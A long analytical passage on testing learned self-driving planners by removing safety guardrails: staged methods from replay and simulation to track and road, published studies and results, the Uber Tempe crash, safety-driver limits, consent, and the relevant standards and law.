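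One death isn't enough to estimate how often suppressed braking leads to a crash. The NTSB does not report how many false alarms the delay prevented or how many real hazards it let through, so nobody can calculate whether the delay made Uber's testing more or less dangerous overall. The crash is also weak evidence about learned planners, because Uber's planner was responding to a false prediction that the road ahead would be clear. A planner that drove perfectly on the information it received might have hit Herzberg too.

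## How is a guardrail-removal test run, and what can be found without one?

Uber weakened its car's braking on public roads with only a distracted driver as backup. A developer testing for failures should instead start by removing the guardrail where a mistake would do no harm, and remove it on the road last, if at all. Developers have published parts of such a procedure but apparently never all of it, so some of the steps below are inferences from research.

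### One rule, six steps

For example, a rule might keep the self-driving car at least one metre from the side of a parked car. If the learned planner's trajectory passes closer, the rule moves the trajectory sideways, or holds the car back when there is no room.

| Step | What to measure | When to stop or go back | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the failures the rule may hide | How often the rule acts, and the gap the planner wanted | The log already identifies the cause | Inferred from research on planner failures |
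| Remove one rule | Change from the full system | A second rule catches the same errors, so test the two together | Common in published simulations |
| Replay recorded scenes | Smallest gap in each planned trajectory | New scenes reveal no new causes | Replay is documented; the stopping point is inferred |
| Run closed-loop simulation | Actual gap, contacts, recovery | Any contact still lacks an explanation | Simulation is documented; the stopping point is inferred |
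| Drive on a closed track | Actual gap, takeovers | A failure occurs that simulation did not predict | Motional did this with real vehicles; dummies are inferred from crash-avoidance tests |
| Drive on a public road | Actual gap, actions by the backstop | The backstop acts once | Motional did this with a human operator; an automatic backstop is inferred |

The test starts with a list of reasons why the planner might pass too close, because each would produce a different pattern. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, found that their learned planner sometimes grazed obstacles in simulation, most often because it returned to its lane too early. If the tested planner does the same, the gap should be smallest at the far end of the parked car. If the perception software draws the parked car too narrow, the gap will be adequate in the planner's input but too small in reality. If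 the planner copies human drivers who pass at 80 centimetres, its gap will match theirs, and the rule may be stricter than it needs to be. The log of when the rule triggered may be enough to distinguish these causes, in which case the developer need not remove the rule.

Removing several rules at once shows their combined effect, but not which rule hid which errors. Le Large and colleagues measured the effect of Mosaic's verifier together with that of its stronger emergency brake, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. Removing a single rule can also understate its effect if another rule catches the same errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a collision check backs up the distance rule, and the car touches a parked car once with both rules on, twice without the distance rule, three times without the collision check, and 20 times without either. Removed one at a time,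 each rule looks almost useless. With five rules, a developer would need 32 versions of the system to test every combination, but only six to test the full system and each single removal. It makes sense to also test removing a pair only where the two rules overlap.

For the replay step, the developer gives the planner recorded scenes with parked cars and measures how close each planned trajectory comes to them. This open-loop test takes little enough computation to run on every such scene in the archive. If 10,000 independent scenes produce no gap under a metre, the true rate of such gaps is probably below about 3 in 10,000. The rule is then hiding few close passes in situations like those recorded, where a competent driver had already put the car in a sensible position.

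Closed-loop simulation also shows whether the car hits the parked one, at what speed, and whether it recovers. One run per scene is not enough, because the same test can end differently each time. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated scene in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, goes round a stationary car and then sometimes cuts off another waiting at a traffic light. Apollo collided in 4 of 20 runs. At that rate, a developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

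The developer should also count how often the remaining guardrails act. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that robot developers must report this figure alongside the collision rate, since a system that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

Grouping the failures by cause is mostly manual work. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) also tested Apollo in simulation and found 520 hazardous behaviours. They first sorted these by what the system and the simulator had recorded, such as whether the car was going round an object, why it had stopped, and which error message appeared. That left 156 distinct cases, which they traced to 15 root causes. For the parked car, a developer could sort failures by where the gap was smallest, the car's speed, and the error in the parked car's detected position. The best way to check a group is to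 try a repair, because if one change removes every failure in the group, the failures probably shared a cause. Kim and colleagues did this for four of their 15 causes and saw no side effects from the repairs.

On a closed track, a soft dummy can stand in for the parked car. The developer is now checking whether the simulation modelled the tyres, brakes and sensors correctly, so an unpredicted failure is a reason to return to simulation even if it did no harm. After their two track takeovers, Heim and colleagues re-ran the drives in simulation and confirmed that the planner's trajectory would have hit the vehicle ahead, and that a stricter optimiser setting would have prevented the collision. They then repeated the scenarios on the track with that setting, and the car stopped safely.

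On a public road, the backstop has to work even when the planner and the perception software are both wrong. A safety driver is a weak backstop for this rule. If the car drifts towards a parked car at half a metre per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must notice the drift while the gap is still 75 centimetres, when little looks wrong. A second, automatic limit at 40 centimetres, with its own distance sensors, would leave 0.8 seconds to steer away. The carmaker's emergency braking would probably not help, since it responds to objects in front of the car, not beside it.

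### What developers have reported

There are few first-hand accounts of tests run with guardrails removed, and most of those tests had aims other than finding failure modes. Motional has published two accounts of tests with a real car and a learned planner. Phan-Minh and colleagues drove the Las Vegas Strip without their filter to validate the planner, and Heim and colleagues switched off obstacle limits on a track to show that the limits worked.

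Woven Planet's engineers came closer to finding failures routinely, but only in simulation. Niendorf and Agon describe how the team automatically tested the learned planner at regular intervals, both by itself and as part of the full system. The team looked for scenes where the planner did badly and added them to the planner's training data. It also built an evaluation system that learned from safety drivers' takeovers and notes. On the road, Vitelli and colleagues kept the fallback layer on.

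The longest public record of removing hand-written rules from a system driven on real roads is from comma.ai, which makes openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose users supervise the car. For years openpilot relied on detected lane lines to keep the car in its lane, because the learned path alone tended to drift. Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, writes that the company first offered steering without lane lines as an option in March 2021 and made it the default in July 2022. Learned speed control has been available as an experimental option since November 2022. The release notes for *openpilot 0.10* describe removing a hand-tuned optimiser from steering and from the experimental speed control.

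Comma.ai loosened the speed rules in stages. According to *openpilot 0.9.0*, experimental mode kept the rule for following the vehicle ahead but turned the driver's set speed from a target into an upper limit. The release notes warned users to expect frequent mistakes. In *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai acknowledges that earlier models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway. Turning the set speed into a limit probably made this failure visible, because the car would previously have aimed for the set speed regardless of the model's output.

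Removing one rule can also mean adding others. In *Imitation Learning*, comma.ai's founder, geohot (2023), says that removing the lane lines took "a whole bunch of other hand coding", and that some of the remaining assumptions break down more in speed control than in steering. A developer who tests such a system before and after the change is therefore comparing two sets of rules.

The company wanted openpilot to drive better, and lane lines and speed targets are closer to hand-written planning than to guardrails. None of these accounts describes a developer taking a guardrail off a learned planner on an open road to see how it fails. Companies seldom publish their internal tests, so the practice may be more common than is publicly known.

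### How much of the planner shows through Lab2Car

Lab2Car, the optimiser that Heim and colleagues built, lets a developer run an unfinished planner on real roads with guardrails on. It adjusts the planner's rough trajectory to keep it within safe limits.

When an obstacle is well to the side of the proposed path, the guardrail limits only how far the car may move sideways. When an obstacle is on or near the path, the guardrail can also limit how far forward the car may go. If the planner proposed a path 30 centimetres from a parked car, the guardrail would therefore make the car pass at a safer distance. If the path led straight into the parked car, the car would probably stop behind it. An observer could see on which side the planner's path passed the parked car, but not how close the path came to it.

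The strictest setting hides more because it always makes the car yield, so nobody can tell from the drive whether the planner would have yielded by itself. The next setting also lets the car go first, which makes the planner's choice visible.

Some faults appear whether the limits are on or off. On the track, the imitation-trained planner, Urban Driver, repeatedly produced plans that kept the car stationary after it had stopped, and the optimiser had no rule to make the car move off. With the limits on, the car handled all nine staged cut-ins but only six of the eight vehicle-following tests.

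Simulation gives a rough measure of what Urban Driver itself contributed. When the optimiser followed the shape of Urban Driver's path but ignored its timing, the car hit the vehicle in front 0.551 times per scene. Following the timing as well cut this to 0.057, and adding the strictest limits cut it to 0.010. So Urban Driver's choice of speed prevented most of these collisions, and the limits prevented most of the rest. Following the other two planners' timing made little difference.

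Heim and colleagues suggest comparing the rough trajectory with the final one, and re-running drives in simulation with other settings, to reveal planner behaviour that the optimiser masks. For the distance rule, this would show the gap the planner originally proposed each time it passed a parked car, at no added risk.

The Lab2Car team has reported using the system on public roads only with a hand-written planner, which covered 641 metres around casino entrances in Las Vegas without a safety takeover. That planner ignores moving objects, so the optimiser did all the yielding. Removing the optimiser's limits for moving objects would only have shown that the planner does not yield, which the developers already knew.

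### Recording without control

In log-only mode, a new planner can record the gap it would have left while a person, or an older planner, drives past the parked car. Comma.ai used the same idea for a narrower purpose when one release of openpilot estimated each car's steering delay "in shadow mode", without using the estimates. After checking the data from users' cars, the company began using the estimates for steering in the next release.

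A log-only test uses real sensors in real traffic, adds almost no risk, and can run on a whole fleet. But a disagreement between the planner and the driver isn't necessarily an error, since distances of 80 and 120 centimetres may both be reasonable. Like a trigger log, the record doesn't show what would have happened after a mistake.

The developer can also run the distance rule in log-only mode while a person drives. Each time the driver safely passes closer than a metre, the rule logs a correction that would have been needless. The developer can use these logs to estimate the false-alarm rate. A removal test in simulation can provide that estimate only if the simulated parked cars and perception errors are realistic.

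### Changing one input at a time

A developer can also put the planner in a difficult position without waiting for its own errors to take it there. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed PlanT 2.0, a learned planner for the CARLA simulator, partly for this purpose. It takes a list of objects as input instead of camera images, so the team could move, add or delete an object and see how the trajectory changed. The planner was strong, completing 83.8% of the scenarios in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark.

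The changes exposed several faults:

- When the team moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own. When the team deleted the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it drove at the sign.
- When the car started closer to an obstacle, the planner did not steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle.
- When the team turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to overtake, the planned speed jumped despite oncoming traffic. The hand-written expert that produced the training data had only ever pulled out when the road was clear.
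- When a parked car was about to pull out, the planner slowed as the distance shrank, but below six metres it planned to drive on at 36 kilometres per hour.

A guardrail that kept the car well back from parked cars could completely hide the last fault. The team also traced the grazing of obstacles to the planned trajectory, since the expert used the same controller without touching anything. The expert had passed so close to obstacles that even small errors in copying it led to contact, so the team suggests larger margins in the training data.

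Most of these findings include a probable cause, which the simulated ablations usually lacked. But they come from one planner with perfect information about the objects around it, and some are based on only a few scenes. They also don't show how often the planner would get into such positions by itself. For example, a planner might fail badly when it is four metres from a car that is pulling out, but almost never get that close.

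*ExceptionDrive* (2026) applies a similar method to camera-based planners by editing a hazard into their input images. The best of seven planners responded appropriately to the hazard in only 21% of cases. The planner whose trajectory changed most was not the safest, so a change in trajectory is not evidence that a planner responded well.

### Searching for failures and replaying them

A developer who perturbs inputs has to guess which changes matter, whereas a search program can try thousands of them. Kim and colleagues guided their search program with the internal logic of Apollo's planner, which sorts driving into 14 kinds of scene, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. They found 80 possible transitions between scenes in the code and could test 30 of them. They combined those 30 with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle to make 712 starting scenarios.

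The program then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre. It scored each run by the distance between the vehicles and by how far Apollo strayed from the lane's centre and direction, and used the scores to choose which scenarios to vary next. Of 20,635 test cases, 520 (2.5%) ended in a collision, a standstill or a failed mission, such as not reaching the destination. At least 407 of the 520 involved no collision, so a developer who checked only for crashes would have missed most of them.

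Twenty-three of the failures happened as Apollo edged round an object, as it would a parked car. The team attributed them to a configuration error and fixed it. In another case, Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and could have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but a step that smooths the trajectory for comfort kept it from braking fully. A planner can therefore crash because of a comfort rule, and removing only its safety rules would not reveal this.

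Apollo's planner has readable code, but a learned planner has no list of scenes to guide the search. A search can still find failures without examining the planner's internals. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) altered existing scenarios so that another vehicle cut across the car's path or braked in front of it. The failure rates of two learned planners rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. Almost all the added failures were collisions in which the planner was at fault, and braking would have avoided some of them. For the distance rule, a developer could leave the guardrail on and search for scenes in which the planner proposes the smallest gap.

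After a search finds a collision, the developer needs to reproduce it. Huai and colleagues used eight existing search tools to generate 6,158 simulated scenarios for Apollo, 658 of which ended in a collision. They ran each colliding scenario nine more times. Each round reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, and only 72% recurred in all nine. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but small differences in the timing of messages from the rest of the system change what it receives.

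Their tool, DeFT, records those messages, identifies which ones the planner was using at each moment, and feeds them to the planner alone. These module tests reproduced the faulty trajectory behind each of the 658 collisions every time, and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

Module tests find no new failures. They also pass once the planner stops producing the old faulty trajectory, even if the new one is bad in a different way. A learned planner that samples trajectories at random would need a fixed random seed for repeatable results. But module tests could make removal tests more reliable. If about one collision in ten disappears when nothing has changed, a change of that size after a developer removes a rule may be due to chance.

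### Failures that simple planners avoid

A developer can also expose severe failures by counting them separately from the average score. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) examined DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end system, on the NAVSIM benchmark, where other road users do not react to the car. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 out of 100, but it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes (5.4%) because it hit something, left the road or went the wrong way.

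The team then added penalties for unsafe trajectories during training, and a step during driving that compares slightly altered trajectories and picks the safest. The number of zero scores fell by 48%, to 340, while the average score rose only to 90.3. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer failures to stay on the road, which fell from 448 to 154. The collision-avoidance score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. These additions seem to have benefited much more from a map than from predictions of other road users. Because the team added the penalties and the driving step together, the result does not show how many failures each prevented.

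Sural and Rajkumar also say that simple rule-based planners can easily avoid such failures, but they did not test one. Look tested hand-written planners in the HUGSIM tests of UniAD described earlier. UniAD's own planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, even though its final step adjusts the trajectory to avoid collisions. The best hand-written planner hit one in 13 of the 80, so simple planners do avoid many of these failures, but "easily" is an overstatement. Against cars that steered towards it, the hand-written planner had no advantage.

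For the distance rule, if a hand-written planner replaced the learned one and left a safe gap with the same perception, that would show the learned planner was at fault.

### When removal is worth the cost

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in closed-loop simulation | What the planner does after its own uncorrected error | Faults in real sensors, tyres and human reactions | Computing time and a realistic simulator |
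| Removal on a track | The same, with a real car | Rare situations and ordinary traffic | A closed site, staff and possible damage |
| Log-only comparison | Disagreements in real traffic | What follows a mistake | Low once a fleet is driving |
| Perturbed inputs | Which input triggers a fault | How often the fault occurs in practice | Low for lists of objects, higher for camera images |
| Guided search | Failures nobody thought to test | Failures that its score does not reward | Thousands of simulations and manual sorting |
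| Module tests | Whether a known failure persists | New failures | Low after the first recording |
| Separate count of severe failures | Failures hidden by a good average | Causes, unless someone reviews the scenes | Low on an existing benchmark |

Removing a guardrail is the only way to let the car go where the planner's own mistakes take it. Perturbing the planner's inputs is the closest alternative, but the developer has to choose the positions and may not think of the one that the planner's errors lead to. Removal has little downside in simulation. Developers can use logs and module tests first to narrow down which rule to remove and which scenes to run.

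The case for removal on a public road is much weaker. A developer can place a dummy on a track and send the car past it hundreds of times, so testing the distance rule on a road would add risk but little information. A road test would show something new only if a failure depends on how real people behave around the car, as when a cyclist swerves out from behind a parked van. Those are also the failures most likely to injure someone while the rule is off.

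## How do safety engineers justify and criticise the practice?

A developer who takes a guardrail off a car in traffic exposes other people to errors the guardrail would have stopped, and owes them a good reason. Nobody appears to have published a full defence of doing this with a learned planner. The defence below is pieced together from safety standards and engineers' published arguments, most of which concern road testing in general.

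### The argument for removal

The argument runs as follows:

1. Once a developer has repaired the failures it knows about, most of the remaining risk comes from failures it does not know about.
2. Guardrails hide some of those failures.
3. No guardrail catches everything, so a hidden fault in the planner can still cause a crash.
4. The developer should therefore provoke the failures deliberately, in the place where they do the least harm.

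Unknown failures are a central concern of ISO 21448, an international standard for carmakers on cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in a specification or components that perform too poorly. A planner that cuts corners has such an insufficiency. It runs as trained and does harm only when something triggers the fault, such as a kerb that juts into the turn. ISO's 2021 draft explicitly includes systems that use machine learning.

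Engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. Once engineers discover a hazardous scenario, they can repair the fault behind it. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from ASAM, a body that writes standards for automotive testing, describes the goal as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

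In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, explains that failure modes are extremely hard to predict because developers cannot model every possibility in training. For example, nobody had anticipated that cars would brake suddenly for no obvious reason. She regards testing, mostly in the real world, as the key to reducing such errors. Although she is a prominent critic of the industry, she would probably accept much of the case for looking for failures.

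Switching off guardrails to search for new failures makes sense only after the developer has dealt with the failures it already knows about. Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so that hazard was familiar long before the Tempe crash. A team with a hundred logged but unfixed failures would probably reduce risk more by fixing them than by switching off a guardrail to find another.

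Simulated tests leave little doubt that guardrails hide failures. Engineers can find many of these failures without removing the guardrails by logging when they trigger, but the log doesn't show how the planner behaves after an uncorrected mistake.

The claim that no guardrail is complete is also true, but it supports removing a guardrail only if the failures it catches and the failures it misses often have the same cause. A developer can find the gaps in a guardrail by leaving it on and studying the crashes that still happen. Switching it off mostly adds failures that it would have caught.

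Suppose a planner turns too close to the kerb because it underestimates the car's width. The guardrail catches the error when the map shows the kerb, but not in the one case in 20 where the kerb is missing from the map. Switching the guardrail off gives the developer 20 times as many examples of the fault, and fixing the fault also prevents the crashes at unmapped kerbs. If the crashes that the guardrail fails to prevent have some other cause, such as sensors missing a cyclist, switching it off does not help prevent them.

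Some engineers would rather improve the guardrail than remove it. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner describe machine-learned driving as brittle and hard to inspect, and one of the strategies they list is a run-time safety monitor built as traditional, high-integrity software. Such a monitor is attractive when engineers can state the danger as a rule, such as "stay off the pavement". It is less help with the unforeseen dangers that a discovery test is meant to find.

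The standards support deliberately provoking failures, but engineers can do this without removing guardrails. ISO's 2021 draft lists injecting potential triggering conditions as one example of verification. ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers* likewise describes building simulated scenarios that bring out unexpected behaviour. Both methods change the situation around the car.

### Waymo's claim about supervised miles

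In August 2026, Waymo made a similar argument about people masking a system's problems. The company wrote that a developer can run billions of miles in simulation or under human supervision, but a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving. It argued that driverless operation reveals novel situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

The mechanism is plausible. A safety driver who sees a delivery rider wobble may brake before the planner has to decide anything, and the record then shows an ordinary takeover. But Waymo does not report how many situations it found only after removing the driver. It also has a commercial interest in the claim. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, a total few competitors can approach. Several competitors are instead trying to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone,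 which the same article calls "a false summit".

If Waymo is right, the case for removing a guardrail on a public road is weaker. The developer would rely on a safety driver instead, and the driver's interventions would hide failures much as the guardrail did. The driver could wait longer before intervening to let each failure develop further, but that would make the test more dangerous.

Waymo is not arguing for the removal of automatic guardrails, either, since its driverless cars keep theirs on.

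### The comparison with fault injection

A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software, such as a dead sensor. Engineers who work to it often inject faults, for example by corrupting a signal or cutting power to a component, to check that the car's safety mechanisms respond. A defender of guardrail removal could cite this as a precedent for deliberately impairing a car to improve its safety.

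Removing a guardrail is fault injection in the ordinary sense when the developer wants to know what happens if the guardrail itself fails. A fallback layer runs on a computer that can crash, and switching the layer off shows whether some other protection takes over.

In a discovery test, the fault is already in the planner, and the developer removes the mechanism that would have responded to it. ISO 26262 offers little support for this. According to ISO's 2021 draft of ISO 21448, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with departures from it. A planner that cuts corners because it learned to has not departed from its intended functionality.

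ISO 21448 covers bad decisions by a working planner. But the draft is written for production vehicles, and its treatment of misuse leaves out intentional changes to how a system operates. A developer can therefore cite it as a reason to look for the planner's failures, but needs a separate argument to justify the danger the test creates.

### Are they failures of the real product?

The car in a removal test differs from the one the developer means to sell, so critics can fairly object that a team may spend months repairing behaviour that no customer would ever meet. For example, a planner tested without its guardrail may cross a kerb and then drive along the pavement for ten seconds. With the guardrail, the finished car would have been back in its lane within half a second.

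A careful developer investigates such a failure further. It fits the term "potential functional insufficiency" in ISO's draft, which means a weakness that nobody has yet shown to cause hazardous behaviour. The developer can repeat the scene with the guardrail on, then vary the conditions the guardrail depends on, for example by deleting the kerb from the map or delaying a sensor reading. If the fault gets past the guardrail in any of these variations, the product is at risk. Otherwise, the repair can probably wait, unless a later version removes or loosens the guardrail.

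Removing guardrails also hides some real failures. Cummings describes a Cruise car that began a left turn on a feasible path, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car hit it, injuring passengers in both cars. Cummings does not say which part of the software triggered the stop. If a guardrail did, a test without that guardrail would have shown the car completing the turn safely.

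Switching off a component can cause new faults unrelated to the planner. For example, the motion controller may expect a message from the fallback layer several times a second and repeat its last command if none arrives. A crash caused this way would not be evidence about the planner. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018, is the main published guidance on road tests of prototypes. To address a similar risk, it recommends that developers analyse and test every interface between a car's production and experimental parts, including the ways each could fail. The same check makes sense when a developer removes a part.

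### How good a backstop is a safety driver?

When the guardrail is removed on the road, a person usually has to provide the protection it gave. MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organisation, states that humans make poor safety drivers because they need time to understand a situation and often lack formal training on the automated system. It suggests that a car relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than a fully automated one. Sumwalt told the US Senate that drivers are poor at monitoring automation, and that research shows they often disengage from driving, sometimes for long periods.

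Sumwalt was discussing ordinary owners of partly automated cars, and trained test drivers may do better. The operators in Waymo's Phoenix data clearly provided protection, but the number of contacts they prevented does not give a success rate, because many of the contacts that did happen would have been very hard for an operator to avoid.

A safety driver's takeover time includes the time needed to notice the problem, understand it and act. At 34 miles per hour, a car travels 45 metres before it begins to brake if the driver needs 3 seconds to take over. The Tempe driver braked only after the impact. Takeover times measured after an alarm would understate how long a driver needs in a removal test, because a planner that is making a mistake usually gives no alarm.

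Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars since the 1990s, has studied how the driver and the software affect each other. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a developer has to consider the failures it expects together with how well people can supervise a car that fails in that way. People pay less attention to a system that seldom errs, so an improvement in the software can make a test more dangerous. Some invented figures show how:

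| Planner's dangerous errors | Share the driver misses | Errors that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 0.1% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 1,000 miles | 2% | One per 50,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 5% | One per 200,000 miles |

The car that makes a mistake once every 1,000 miles is the most dangerous to test here, although its planner is ten times better than the worst one. Its mistakes are too rare to keep the driver alert, but common enough that occasional lapses in attention can cause harm.

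Removing a guardrail makes dangerous errors more frequent, and the driver may not adapt at once. Suppose a driver has spent months in a car that made a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and has come to miss 5% of its errors. If the developer switches off a guardrail and the car now errs once every 500 miles, the same driver will miss an error every 10,000 miles on average, 20 times as often as before. The driver's attention should improve after a few alarming errors, but it will be least reliable in the first days of the test. Retraining the driver on a track with the guardrail off would let some of those errors happen where they are less dangerous.

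### Road users have not agreed to take part

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who compares road tests with drug trials. The co-author argues that someone would surely have halted a drug trial that caused so many deaths, yet manufacturers still test their cars on public roads. The co-author accepts that the two are not legally parallel. They also differ in consent, which strengthens the objection. Volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to take part and can leave, but pedestrians have not agreed, cannot opt out, and cannot tell which rules are switched off in a passing car.

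Brad Templeton, the commentator behind 4brad, defends supervised road tests by comparing them with driving lessons. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, he points out that teenagers begin in a car park but soon have to practise on real roads, beside an instructor who often has a second brake pedal. Other road users have not consented to learner drivers either. On 4brad he also cites ordinary cruise control, which detects neither cars nor pedestrians and seems to work because drivers know they must watch for both. One reader replied that a test car is not cruise control, and that a car that can't handle a situation should not be on the road.

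Both comparisons are reasonable defences of testing an unfinished car, but weaker ones of removing a guardrail. A learner can gain the missing skill only by driving, whereas the developer already has a working protection and chooses to do without it. The developer therefore needs a further justification, as would a driving instructor who switched off a car's emergency braking to see how the learner coped.

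Another common justification is that safer cars will eventually benefit everyone. In a presentation to San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman replied that the benefits come only once the cars are safe, reliable and trusted, while the public bears the risk from unfinished software now. Koopman (2023) proposed that there should be no deaths for several years, and that companies should report injuries, crashes and traffic violations in a form that outsiders can audit.

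Test fleets drive so few miles that a standard of zero deaths is close to the human one. Drivers in the United States kill a pedestrian roughly once every 500 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that tested for a million miles would be expected to cause 0.002 pedestrian deaths, so a developer whose test car kills someone can't plausibly claim to have matched human drivers.

Audited reports give a city's representatives something to object to, though they do not amount to consent. A developer could go further and tell the city which rule it plans to switch off, where and for how long. That would be more useful to residents than a general notice that it is testing self-driving cars nearby, though individual residents would still have no choice.

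### Temporary changes and clean results

A developer who plans to remove a guardrail for a week may never restore it. The car may ride more smoothly without it, the team may have a demonstration to prepare, and restoring it means testing everything again. Uber's engineers reportedly turned off hard braking four months before the Tempe crash and had not fully restored it when the crash happened.

Critics doubt that companies will resist this pressure on their own. Koopman (2023) told Congress that developers have significant incentives to cut corners on safety. Cummings expects them to do so without sufficient regulation and clear industry standards, and argues that companies "should not be left to police themselves". She does not want the technology banned, or even paused.

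The obvious remedy is an expiry date. The software can restore the guardrail at the end of every drive and require fresh approval to remove it again before the next, so that leaving it off takes a deliberate decision. SAE International recommends a weaker safeguard of the same kind in J3018, allowing changes to the driving software during a test only after a qualified person has judged that they pose no unacceptable risk. It also recommends that managers explain to test drivers any update that affects how the car performs. These measures stop a change from persisting because someone forgot to reverse it, but a manager can still decide to keep it.

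A test that goes well can be as misleading as one that goes badly, because it may provide almost no evidence that the removed rule is unnecessary. Suppose a rule prevents one crash every million miles, and a developer drives 10,000 miles without it. There is about a 99% chance that no such crash occurs. A crash-free test would rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 3 per 10,000 miles, which is 300 times the rate the rule prevents.

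That calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Cars in a fleet run the same software, and a snowstorm or a power cut affects many of them at once, so 10,000 miles in fine weather may reveal even less than the formula suggests. MITRE objects more generally to using mileage as proof of safety. UL Solutions, a company that assesses products against safety standards, notes that UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, doesn't specify a number of test miles, and that developers are expected to argue for safety from a combination of evidence.

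A developer can still use a clean result if it decides beforehand what the result would mean. For example, if the planner passes 500 parked cars without coming within a metre of any of them, that shows how it handled ordinary passes, but not whether the rule can be removed.

### What the standards require

None of the main standards appears to set specific conditions for switching off a guardrail in a road test.

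| Standard | What it covers | Bearing on a removed guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in production vehicles that work as built | Supports looking for unknown hazards |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Supports testing what happens when a guardrail fails |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that no human supervises | Does not cover road tests of prototypes |
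| SAE J3018 | Prototypes on public roads with a test driver inside | Recommends that qualified staff assess software changes during a test |

UL 4600 is the most relevant standard for how a developer should argue for safety, because it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But that case covers a finished vehicle without a human supervisor. UL says the standard has no pass or fail criteria, sets no acceptable level of risk and does not benchmark the road testing of prototypes. A developer could therefore have a complete UL 4600 case for its driverless car but no equivalent for a supervised test with one guardrail off. The third edition, from 2023, was still the latest listed by ANSI, the US standards institute, in June 2026.

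UL 4600 also guarantees less scrutiny than an outsider might expect. The standard requires an independent assessor, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor can work for the developer. The developer does not have to make the safety case public. Koopman was a principal contributor to the standard and considers it a framework into which ISO 26262 and other standards fit.

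SAE International's J3018 comes closest to covering this situation. It applies to prototypes that do all the driving within their limits while a test driver sits in the car, and it excludes simulation, closed tracks and remote supervision. The December 2020 edition was still listed as current in May 2026. J3018 is a recommended practice, so a developer can ignore it unless a regulator or a contract requires it. Its advice on software changes refers to tuning during a test, which arguably doesn't include switching off a guardrail in the workshop the night before, but the reason for an assessment is the same in both cases.

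SAE International also accepts log-only testing, which it calls shadow mode, as one way to show that experimental software is safe enough for the road. Engineers using this method for a removal test first record what the unguarded planner would have done while something else drives the car.

### What the law requires

The US does not appear to have a nationwide rule on disabling a guardrail. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, and Sumwalt pointed out that this division works poorly when a computer and a person share control of a test car. When he testified in 2019, 21 states had no rules on such tests, and the rules in the other 29 varied considerably. Some states have changed their rules since, so these figures are only a rough guide to 2026. Whether a developer must tell anyone that it has switched off a guardrail still depends largely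 on the state and the terms of any permit.

Critics were still calling for firmer rules years after Tempe. Koopman told Congress in July 2023 that regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies' ability to develop driverless cars. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer advocacy group, argues that public safety suffers when carmakers face no firm, enforceable requirements. Its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) lists questions for regulators to ask companies before allowing them to operate. A regulator could use such a list to ask which protections are off, but the answers are useful only to the extent that the regulator has the power to check them.

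Federal standards did not require the Volvo emergency braking system that Uber switched off. Once the postponed rule makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars, a developer who disables the carmaker's system on one of them may need an exemption.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly covers deployment. *Automated Vehicles*, the UK government's consultation on the safety principles the Act requires, describes technical approval of the vehicle, authorisation to drive without a human driver, and monitoring once it is in use. The benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver, a phrase the Department for Transport found people did not clearly understand. In early 2026 the law firm Stewarts reported that the government had recently closed its call for evidence on the regulatory framework and would use the responses to draft the detailed regulations. Trials with a safety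 driver run mostly under ordinary road traffic law, and the safety driver keeps a driver's usual duties, so the new benchmark does not settle whether a developer may switch off a guardrail during such a trial.

The European Union approves types of vehicle for sale, but member states generally decide who may test a prototype on their roads. A developer running the same guardrail-removal test in two countries might have to satisfy two authorities.

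### How the verdict changes with the place

The objections carry different weight in a simulator, on a track and in traffic.

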